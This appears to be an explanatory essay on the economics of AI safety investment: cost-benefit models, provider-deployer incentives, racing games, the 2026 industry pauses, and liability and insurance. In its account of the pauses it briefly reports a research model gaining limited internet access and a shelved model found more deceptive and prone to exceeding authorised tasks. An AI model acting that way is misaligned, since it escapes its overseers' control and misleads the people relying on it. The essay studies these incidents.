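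Baker thinks the company would lose everything well before damages reached $800 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. Baker estimates that the company could lose at most $400 billion and that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The expected damage is then $500 million, of which the company would bear $40 million.

How much this matters depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Baker's figures fit a model in which every $20 million spent on safety makes the attack ten times less likely. If the expected loss is *L* before any spending, then after spending *x* million dollars it is

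*L* × 10^(−*x*/20).

With this formula, another dollar of spending prevents less than a dollar of expected loss once the remaining loss falls below about $8.7 million, whatever the initial loss *L*. The company's expected loss starts at $40 million and reaches that point after it spends $13.3 million. Society's expected loss starts at $500 million, so the best level of spending for society is $35.2 million.

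The company therefore spends a little over a third of what it should, and a moderate shortfall in spending can leave a much larger shortfall in safety. Because the company counts only 8% of the damage, it stops spending when the expected loss it counts is $8.7 million. The true expected loss at that point is 12.5 times as large, or about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which doesn't match the other figures.)

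Baker's numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a $5 trillion attack or what it would cost to reduce it. The model also leaves out the company's executives, who would lose their jobs and reputations in a catastrophe, might go to prison, and might care about the victims. On the other hand, a company with little to lose has an even weaker incentive than the one in Ball's example. A start-up worth $8 billion could pay only 0.16% of $5 trillion in damage. The safeguard that was worth $800 million to the larger company would be worth $8 million to the start-up, although the attack would be just as destructive.

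## How much safety do AI suppliers and their customers choose unaided?

In Baker's calculation, one company decided alone how much safety to buy. Most AI products involve both a provider and a deployer, and each can leave some of the safety work to the other. Researchers have modeled mathematically how much safety such companies choose when no law requires any. The models contain no data on what real companies spend, so they are useful mainly for showing which factors affect that choice.

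### One company's security budget

The simplest model comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *L* be the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. An attempt succeeds with probability *v* if the company spends nothing extra. If it spends *z* dollars, that probability falls to

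*v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*,

where *α* and *β* measure how well the spending works. The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, which happens at

*z* = ((*vβαL*)^(1/(*β*+1)) − 1) / *α*.

Suppose *L* is $400,000, any attack on the unprotected system would succeed (*v* = 1), *β* is 1 and *α* is 0.00001. The formula gives spending of $100,000, which halves the chance of a successful attack and so cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut it by only about $67,000 more.

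Gordon and Loeb prove that under this formula a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra protection. When *β* is 1 the limit is 25%, which the example reaches. The 37% limit also holds under a second formula, in which very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same *L* and *α*, spending under that formula is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 10% and 70%, so the company would not pay for extra protection for its most exposed information.

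These limits assume that a company can buy security a dollar at a time. If the only product that works costs $90,000 and removes an expected loss of $100,000, the company should buy it, even though the price is 90% of the expected loss.

*L* includes only the company's own losses. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) added outsiders' losses in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* and found that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. Suppose outsiders would lose $1.2 million in the example, on top of the company's $400,000. The best level of spending for society is then $300,000 instead of $100,000. The missing $200,000 is only 17% of the outsiders' loss, but spending it would cut the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 25% and save outsiders $300,000 on average.

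### How much a deployer adds

Tsoy's model has one provider and several competing deployers, who act in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, such as attacks that testers have found and examples of good answers to them.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each deployer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

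Accidents such as toxic answers cost a deployer money, and more safety data makes them rarer. The deployer's cost for each unit it sells, apart from the access fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *k* is the number of examples the deployer collects and *n* is the number the provider collects, counting the model's original safety as one example. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the deployer's task. If *ρ* is one half, 1,600 of the provider's examples count as much as 40 of the deployer's own. The exponent *β* measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. Safety data can reduce *b*, the penalty for avoidable accidents, but not *a*.

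Each example costs the deployer *λ*, and each extra dollar of cost per unit reduces its profit by *A*. The deployer therefore chooses *k* to make the sum of its accident losses and data costs,

*Ab* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* + *λk*,

as small as possible. Another example is worth buying until the total, *k* + *n*^*ρ*, reaches

*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

The deployer makes up whatever the provider has not supplied:

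*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*).

Suppose *β* is 1, each example costs the deployer $10 (*λ*), and *bA* is $100,000. Then *bA*/*λ* is 10,000 and *k*ₘ is its square root, 100. The deployer adds 60 examples if the provider contributes the equivalent of 40, and none if the provider contributes 120.

If a provider raised its contribution from 40 to 80, each deployer would cut its own work from 60 to 20, which would save it $400 but leave the product no safer. The provider's safety budget alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe an AI product is.

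### Why the provider stops early

The provider's data helps every deployer at once, so it is good value for the industry. Suppose there are 16 deployers, *ρ* is one half, and each example costs the provider $1. The provider charges a subscription and, through negotiation, gets half of what its work saves the deployers.

| Provider's contribution | Cost to provider | Savings for all deployers | Provider's gain | Whole industry's gain |
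|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $400 | $3,200 | $1,200 | $2,800 |
| 40 | $1,600 | $6,400 | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| 60 | $3,600 | $9,600 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| 80 | $6,400 | $12,800 | $0 | $6,400 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $16,000 | −$2,000 | $6,000 |

The provider stops at 40, although the industry would earn the most at 80. It pays for the data before it negotiates fees, and then recovers only half of what the data is worth to others. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. The deployers would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't because they negotiate their fees separately.

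The provider does more if it has more customers or more bargaining power. With 69 deployers and the other numbers unchanged, it would contribute about 120, and the deployers would add nothing. Tsoy also finds that a provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the token, which is the usual practice. A token fee is an expensive way to fund the provider's safety work because it raises the deployer's cost on every sale and so weakens the deployer against its rivals.

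### Why deployers may spend too much

When a deployer's accident costs fall, part of its gain is business taken from rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's profit. The size of that part depends on *γ*, which measures how easily customers can replace one deployer's product with another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

With 16 deployers and *γ* at one half, five-sixths of what a deployer gains by cutting its accident costs comes from its rivals. The industry's profit would be highest with safety data worth about 41 examples per product, but competition pushes the total to 100. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which tougher competition on quality always lowers deployers' profits because they have to pay for more training.

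Customers benefit from this competition through lower prices. When Tsoy counts their gains together with the industry's profit, a measure called market welfare, the best total in this example rises to about 94. Deployers still spend slightly too much. In general they do so by this measure if

*γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* > 2,

where *m* is the number of deployers. With 16 deployers, this is true when *γ* is above one third. With only two it is never true, so they spend too little.

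But more competition can also reduce safety. Each additional deployer leaves the others with fewer sales, and so with fewer accidents to prevent. In Tsoy's model, *k*ₘ therefore falls as the number of deployers grows, and total safety falls with it until there are enough deployers for the provider to do all the safety work.

The result also depends on deployers paying for accidents. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, companies spend too little on security when competing for clients who can't see how much each company spends. Either a minimum standard or a law that moves the cost of attacks from clients to companies fixes this. A minimum standard could do the same for medical chatbots.

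*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a harsher version, in which deployers decide how much effort to put into checking an AI's work. A deployer that bears none of the cost of mistakes makes no effort. A deployer that bears some of the cost still does too little, because its checking also produces tools and lessons that other deployers can use for free. Deployers in Tsoy's model have no such reason to wait for each other, since each deployer's data helps only itself.

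### What standards, audits, fines and subsidies change

Tsoy's formulas also show how each company would respond to a policy. The table applies them to the example with 16 deployers.

| Policy | Provider contributes | Each deployer adds | Total safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deployers' products must reach 80 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deployers' products must reach 150 | 40 | 110 | 150 |
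| Provider must contribute 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Provider must contribute 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Fines double the penalty for avoidable accidents | 40 | 101 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves deployers' data costs | 20 | 121 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves provider's data costs | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A minimum standard for deployers has no effect if it is below *k*ₘ, because deployers already exceed that standard. A government that set the standard at 80 could report that every company complied, even though the standard had not made any product safer.

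A standard of 150 increases safety, but no deployer would choose it, because it costs each one another $500 in data and saves at most $333 in accidents. It is still worth having if it also prevents more than $167 of harm to outsiders per deployer, and in that case it falls into the incentive gap. Deployers save less when all their rivals must comply, because none of them can then win customers by being safer. If the standard is too strict, deployers stop using the model.

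An audit that requires the provider to contribute 80 raises the industry's profit by $1,600, because the provider can do the work more cheaply than 16 deployers can do it separately. The deployers gain $3,200 and the provider loses $1,600. The requirement pays for itself, as the strong version of the Porter hypothesis predicts, but through a better division of labour instead of an innovation. The products are exactly as safe as before. To make them safer, the audit would have to require more than 100.

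Fines increase safety whichever company does the work, but with diminishing returns. Doubling *b*, the penalty for avoidable accidents, raises *k*ₘ from 100 to about 141 and reduces those accidents by 29%. A government would have to quadruple the penalty to halve them.

A subsidy increases safety only if it goes to the right company. While deployers are still adding data, a subsidy to them raises the total. A subsidy to the provider only replaces data the deployers would have added, as the audit at 80 did. It does make the industry more profitable, so a government could recover part of the money through taxes. Once the provider contributes so much that deployers add nothing, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total.

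Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, safety stays the same and the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. This assumes that every deployer can pay the damages it owes. If one can't, moving its liability to a provider that can pay would give the provider a reason to prevent the whole loss.

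Adding new liability leads companies to buy more safety data if that data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the liability is closer to a tax on sales, and companies that sell less also invest less in safety.

### When a weak standard makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard can make a product less safe, whereas in Tsoy's model it has no effect at worst. The simplest version of the paper's model has one provider and one deployer, who first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then sets the product's initial level of safety, and the deployer can raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product.

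Suppose each unit of safety brings in $1 million, the two companies split the revenue equally, and adding an amount of safety *x* costs *x*² million dollars. A company that adds *x* gets *x*/2 million dollars in extra revenue. It does best by adding 0.25, so the product's total safety reaches 0.5, and each company earns $187,500 after costs.

Now suppose a law requires the deployer to sell a product with safety of at least 0.49. The provider can leave all the safety work to the deployer. The deployer then spends $240,100 and receives $245,000, its half of the revenue, so it stays in business with a profit of $4,900. The provider earns $245,000 without doing any safety work, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

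The fall in safety can be much larger. With the same equal split, a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, because the provider would earn $190,000 by adding nothing, slightly more than it earned before. If the standard were below 0.375, the provider would earn less by adding nothing, so it would add as much safety as it would without the law.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard on the deployer backfires. In their example, a standard of 0.49 still backfires when the companies renegotiate the split after learning of the law.

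The two models disagree because their deployers respond differently when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, deployers voluntarily make up the difference until they reach *k*ₘ, so a weak standard gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer adds 0.25 however much the provider contributes. Without a law, a provider that added nothing would have a product at 0.25 and lose revenue. The law prevents that loss by forcing the deployer to fill the gap.

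Tsoy's assumption seems more realistic for common mistakes, where a deployer has less to gain from further training once the model is fairly safe. The other assumption may fit better when the deployer's safety work is separate from the provider's. For example, a hospital might have a doctor review every diagnosis, however carefully the provider trained the model.

Laufer and colleagues also find that standards can raise both companies' profits. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product. Each company adds 0.5, which costs it $250,000, and receives $500,000. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from $187,500 to $250,000.

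The companies couldn't reliably reach this outcome with a promise. Once the provider had added 0.5, the deployer could add only 0.25 and earn $312,500. A provider that expected this would not add 0.5. The law makes the promise binding, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 cases of a larger version of the model, in which companies also choose how capable to make the product. They again found that weak standards aimed mainly at the deployer backfired, while standards that placed similar demands on each company could benefit both.

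The gain in profit depends on customers paying for safety. A standard for something they won't pay for, such as a weapons filter, can still be worthwhile for society, but both companies would lose money by complying.

### What these models leave out

Tsoy's measure of market welfare omits harm to outsiders, and it counts the direct harm that accidents do to customers only where the deployer pays for it. Counting the omitted harm could reverse the finding that deployers may spend too much. In the example, deployers reached a total of 100 when the best total was 94. If the omitted harm that data could prevent is more than a seventh as large as the losses the measure counts, 100 is too little. If it is four times as large, the best total is about 209.

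In an appendix, Tsoy adds direct harm to customers and finds that it doesn't always justify more safety spending, because a safer product is cheaper to supply and deployers sell more of it. If better training cuts accidents from 10 to 9 per thousand uses but people use the product 15% more, total accidents rise. This is likely only when safety data can't prevent most of the accidents.

The policy results assume that a regulator can measure how safe each product is and that fines are large enough that nobody cheats. In practice, a deployer might train its product to pass the regulator's test without making it much safer outside the test, and a standard of 150 would then achieve less than the table shows.

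The main version of the model also makes all deployers alike, so it can't show what happens when a careless company undercuts a careful one. It assumes that AI lowers costs too little to drive anyone out of business. Tsoy excludes catastrophic losses, as do Gordon and Loeb.

Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower their fees but not change how much safety they buy, because a deployer would only gain a better alternative to cite in negotiations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have the same effect as long as deployers only threatened to use them. A deployer that switched to one would lose the provider's contribution and have to buy all 100 examples itself.

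This argument also leaves out the race to release a model first, which can lead providers to favour speed over safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

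## What happens when safety costs time?

Some safety measures delay a release as well as costing money, which matters when providers are racing to release first. A provider may hold back a finished model for more tests, or stop a training run until engineers have fixed a fault. Leike listed delay as a separate part of the alignment tax. Anthropic's researchers cut the computing cost of a misuse filter about 29-fold, but savings like that do little to shorten a delay. More computers can speed up some tests, though people still need time to study the results and fix what they find.

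The cost of a delay depends mostly on what rivals do. Suppose a new model would earn $400 million a month for six months, until competition forces the provider to replace it. If the provider releases it six weeks late and its rivals don't wait, the model sells for only four and a half months and earns $600 million less. If every provider is six weeks late, the replacement can be six weeks late too. The provider then earns the same $2.4 billion six weeks later, which costs it about $26 million at a discount rate of 10% a year. A provider that waits alone may also lose customers who switch to a rival and stay there.

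### Two companies choosing how fast to go

In an invented game, two companies each decide whether to be careful or fast with their next model. The table shows what one company earns, and the same table applies to the other.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 4 |
| Company is fast | 14 | 6 |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 14 by being fast and 10 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the company earns 6 by being fast and 4 by being careful. Being fast earns more either way, so both companies choose it and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, and including it would make the result worse.

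OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) lists five things that make companies more likely to be careful, and four of them correspond to numbers in this table. Companies are more likely to be careful when they gain more from being careful together (the 10), gain less from being fast alone (the 14), lose less when a rival cheats (the 4), or do worse when everyone is fast (the 6). The EU reduced the loss from a rival's cheating when it required electronics makers to use lead-free solder, because a maker that kept using lead could no longer sell there. Nuclear power is an example of companies doing worse together. After the Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole industry, it set up and paid for its own safety inspectorate.

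The fifth is trust, which doesn't help with the original numbers, because a company certain that its rival will be careful still earns more by being fast. Trust matters once the other numbers change. If being the only fast company earned 9 instead of 14, a company would do better by being careful whenever it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

Companies also release more than one model, so each can punish the other later. Suppose both are careful until one cheats by rushing, and then both rush in every later round. The cheater gains 4 in the first round and loses 4 in every later one. Cheating brings no net gain if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If it takes two rounds to discover the cheating, each must value the next round at least about 71% as much, so caution is harder to sustain when companies can't see what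 their rivals are doing. The threat of punishment also doesn't deter a company that thinks the next model will settle the contest, because it expects no later rounds.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled that last case in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins and builds the AI. The AI is safe with the winning team's probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind another team winning.

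How careful the winner is depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own, *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
- If every team knows everyone's, *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up.

In each case *s* can't exceed 1. The third formula is the easiest to check. A runner-up could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as Δ is at least *es*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and teams that care only about winning (*e* = 1), the AI has a 30% chance of being safe. If the teams mind losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), it has a 60% chance.

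The next table uses these formulas to calculate the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams hardly mind losing. In that case an extra team can reduce the danger slightly, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can take more care without falling behind. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about how they compare, because teams that know they are nearly level cut safety the most.

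One reply is that AI has no single winner, because several providers sell models at the same time and a lead may not last. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so giving up safety for a temporary lead makes little sense. The article is about countries, but its point also applies to companies. This argument won't persuade someone who expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that whoever is ahead stays ahead. A small gap also makes Δ small, which in this model means less safety.

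A different objection to the result about information is that teams in the model choose once and cannot respond to a rival's caution. In the repeated game, careful companies need to see what their rivals do, and OpenAI's 2019 article recommends openness about safety spending for this reason. A company might hurry if it learns that a rival is only a month behind, but it might be able to wait if it learns that the rival is still running its safety tests.

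### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down by itself twice in 2026, although the simple game predicts that no company will. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, while Anthropic said it had no need to slow down (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

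In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a successor in mid-November.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than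 a few months apart.

The prediction fit events better in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cite that decision against it. In the game, a rival can exploit an unconditional promise to be careful by being fast and earning 14. A promise to be careful only if the rival is careful too doesn't have this weakness.

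In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The financial stakes are also large. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and investors expect a profit on that spending.

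Even a company that cared only about safety might keep racing. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, supposes that the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% if it races and 60% if it stops.

But this treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing makes the others race too. If the added pressure lowers both of RogerDearnaley's figures by more than 10 percentage points, stopping is the better choice. Nobody can measure this effect, so two people who care equally about safety can disagree about whether to stop.

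### Why did the companies slow down?

An incident can reduce what a company earns by being fast. Suppose OpenAI thought that continuing without a pause would probably lead to another escape, and counted this risk as a loss of 5 units in the two-company game. Being fast would then earn 9 or 1 instead of 14 or 6, and being careful would be better whatever Anthropic did. So self-interest is enough to explain both of OpenAI's pauses.

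GPT-6.1 Astra may have been too unreliable to sell. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Businesses that give an agent access to their files have their own reasons to avoid such a model, so shelving it could have served both safety and commercial interests. The September pause is harder to explain commercially, because it stopped training and evaluation inside the company.

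A shortage of computing capacity could also have made a pause cheaper. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of capacity, in the same month that Altman discussed pausing jointly with rivals at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). During a pause, a company in that position can use some of its idle training computers to serve paying customers.

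Fear of lawsuits and regulators probably played some part. Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost, but that it was worth it to maintain confidence in how American companies develop AI (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected more suits. The other eight states sued two weeks after the September pause ended, so their suits can't have caused the pause.

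This fits Anthropic's delay less well because no incident came before it. Anthropic may have had a large enough lead to give up some of it, as in the third formula of the race model. OpenAI had also lost several weeks during the autumn, so a six-week delay may not have weakened Anthropic's position much. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, but people outside the company can't check that.

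Investors seem not to have minded the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. The shares must have already risen from under $83 the week before to about $91.50, so a rise of this size wasn't unusual. It is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, but they clearly didn't treat it as a disaster.

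Conscience could be a motive in every case, and I would not dismiss it for companies whose own staff ask governments to help slow them down. But a conscientious company with a lead and a calculating one would both have done what Anthropic did. A months-long pause by a company that was clearly behind, with no incident to explain it, would be much better evidence of conscience, and none of the 2026 pauses was like that. They lasted between eleven days and about six weeks, in an industry where leads last a few months. Competition seems to shorten pauses more than it prevents them.

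### How much time a delay buys

Delaying a training run by six weeks may postpone dangerous AI capabilities by much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones them by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run starts, it can use six more weeks of improvements in method, which make up for most of the lost time.

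Anthropic could therefore lose six weeks of sales from its next model while society gains two or three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive. But the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its behavior. If it achieves that, society benefits even if those capabilities arrive no later.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic can still sell the model during the wait. The wait slows a feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next, so its effect carries over into later rounds. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Per week of lost sales,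 such a wait looks much more worthwhile than a late training run, though it slows the company's research and so may cause it to lose its lead.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The waits would cause less delay than one might expect because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from the same forecasting model as Lifland's, so they don't independently confirm Lifland's results.

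Four months is well short of the "extra year or two" hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher about the 14-day promise, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### Proposals for a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November and argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen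 to a company that broke it.

As a yardstick, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*₁, then *p*₂ and so on for *N* tokens, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores.

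Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and spend the money on more reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

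A more complete agreement would need other measurements and someone to check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify such figures. In the repeated game, this would expose cheating sooner. But rivals would also learn from the figures how close the race is, and that kind of knowledge makes the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model less careful. Sharing the figures would be safer among companies that had already agreed on a limit.

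If companies could trust such an agreement, caution would cost them far less. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost a provider $600 million when it waited alone and $26 million when everyone waited. A safety measure that required this delay and reduced the provider's own expected losses by $100 million would fail the adoption test if the provider waited alone but pass it if everyone waited.

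Customers would still have to wait longer for better models, and some of them might be waiting for a medical discovery. Companies could also use safety as an excuse to agree to compete less. Competition regulators are wary of agreements between rivals for that reason, and Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination to need government support.

An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese rivals. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if the companies agreed to give up half of it, they could delay by 3 to 6 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China as well.

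## Which rules make companies pay for the safety that others need?

If AI companies agreed to slow down together, caution would cost each of them less, but they would still leave other people's losses out of their calculations. Governments can change those calculations in several ways. In the earlier example, a deployer didn't buy a $100,000 monitoring system because it was worth only $50,000 to the deployer, although it was worth $150,000 to society. To change that decision, a rule would have to make buying the system worth at least $50,000 more to the deployer, or require the deployer to buy it.

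### What each instrument changes

Liability raises the deployer's own loss from a failure. If courts made it pay half of the $10 million that a failure would cost outsiders, its loss would rise by $5 million. The monitoring system lowers the chance of a failure by one percentage point, so it would save the deployer another $50,000 on average. The government doesn't need to know what monitoring costs or how well it works, because the deployer has a reason to find out. The main weakness is that few victims get any money. If outsiders recovered only 5% of their losses, monitoring would save the deployer an extra $5,000 instead of $50,000, and courts would have to award ten times the actual damage to restore the full saving.

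Fines don't depend on a victim coming forward. A government can fine the deployer for running its chatbot without monitoring, even if nothing has gone wrong. But if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must be at least $500,000 for offenders to pay $50,000 on average. Fines therefore fail when inspections are rare or the law sets a low maximum.

Subsidies and public research that any company can use both lower the cost of the measure. A grant of $50,000 would be enough here, but the government can't easily tell which companies would have bought the system anyway. If nine in ten recipients would have, the government spends $500,000 for each additional system. Subsidies also do little to encourage a measure that drives customers away. If a weapons filter loses a provider $3 million in sales and saves it $2 million in expected losses, the provider would refuse the filter even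 if it were free.

Disclosure can raise sales. The deployer would buy the monitoring system if publishing its safety record brought in $50,000 of profit from new customers. But buyers mostly reward safety that protects them, so disclosure is weakest where outsiders bear the harm. It can still work by embarrassing companies, as when American factories cut their toxic releases after a law made them publish the figures.

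A minimum standard requires the deployer to buy the system but doesn't change the deployer's costs or benefits. The deployer is $50,000 worse off, while society as a whole is $50,000 better off. But the regulator has to know what to require. If the system lowered the chance of failure by half a percentage point instead of one, it would be worth only $90,000 to society, and requiring companies to buy it would waste money. Audits help enforce a standard, but an auditor who depends on the company for next year's work has a reason to be lenient.

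### Compulsory insurance

Damages and fines do little to deter a company that couldn't pay them. Suppose a start-up worth $8 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million in damage. It can lose at most $8 million, so its own expected loss is $80,000 a year, while the expected damage is $2 million. If the law made it insure against the full $200 million, an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge at least $2 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would then save the start-up $1 million a year in premiums, instead of $40,000 in expected losses. A start-up that couldn't afford the premium would have to close, which is the right result if its product is worth less to society than the expected damage.

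The start-up gets the discount only if the insurer can verify the safeguard. LawAI, a research institute, lists the tools insurers use for this: safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer customers, audits or direct monitoring, and refusal to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms. Without such tools, insurance can weaken the start-up's incentive to be safe, because it no longer risks even its own $8 million.

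In the 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) argued that insurance can make AI safer. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to learn what causes them, write safety standards and check that customers follow them. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make the same argument in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, using the example of eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC and Trout consults for it, so all three have a business interest in the idea. AIUC also wrote a safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which draws on existing public frameworks, according to Fortune (2025).

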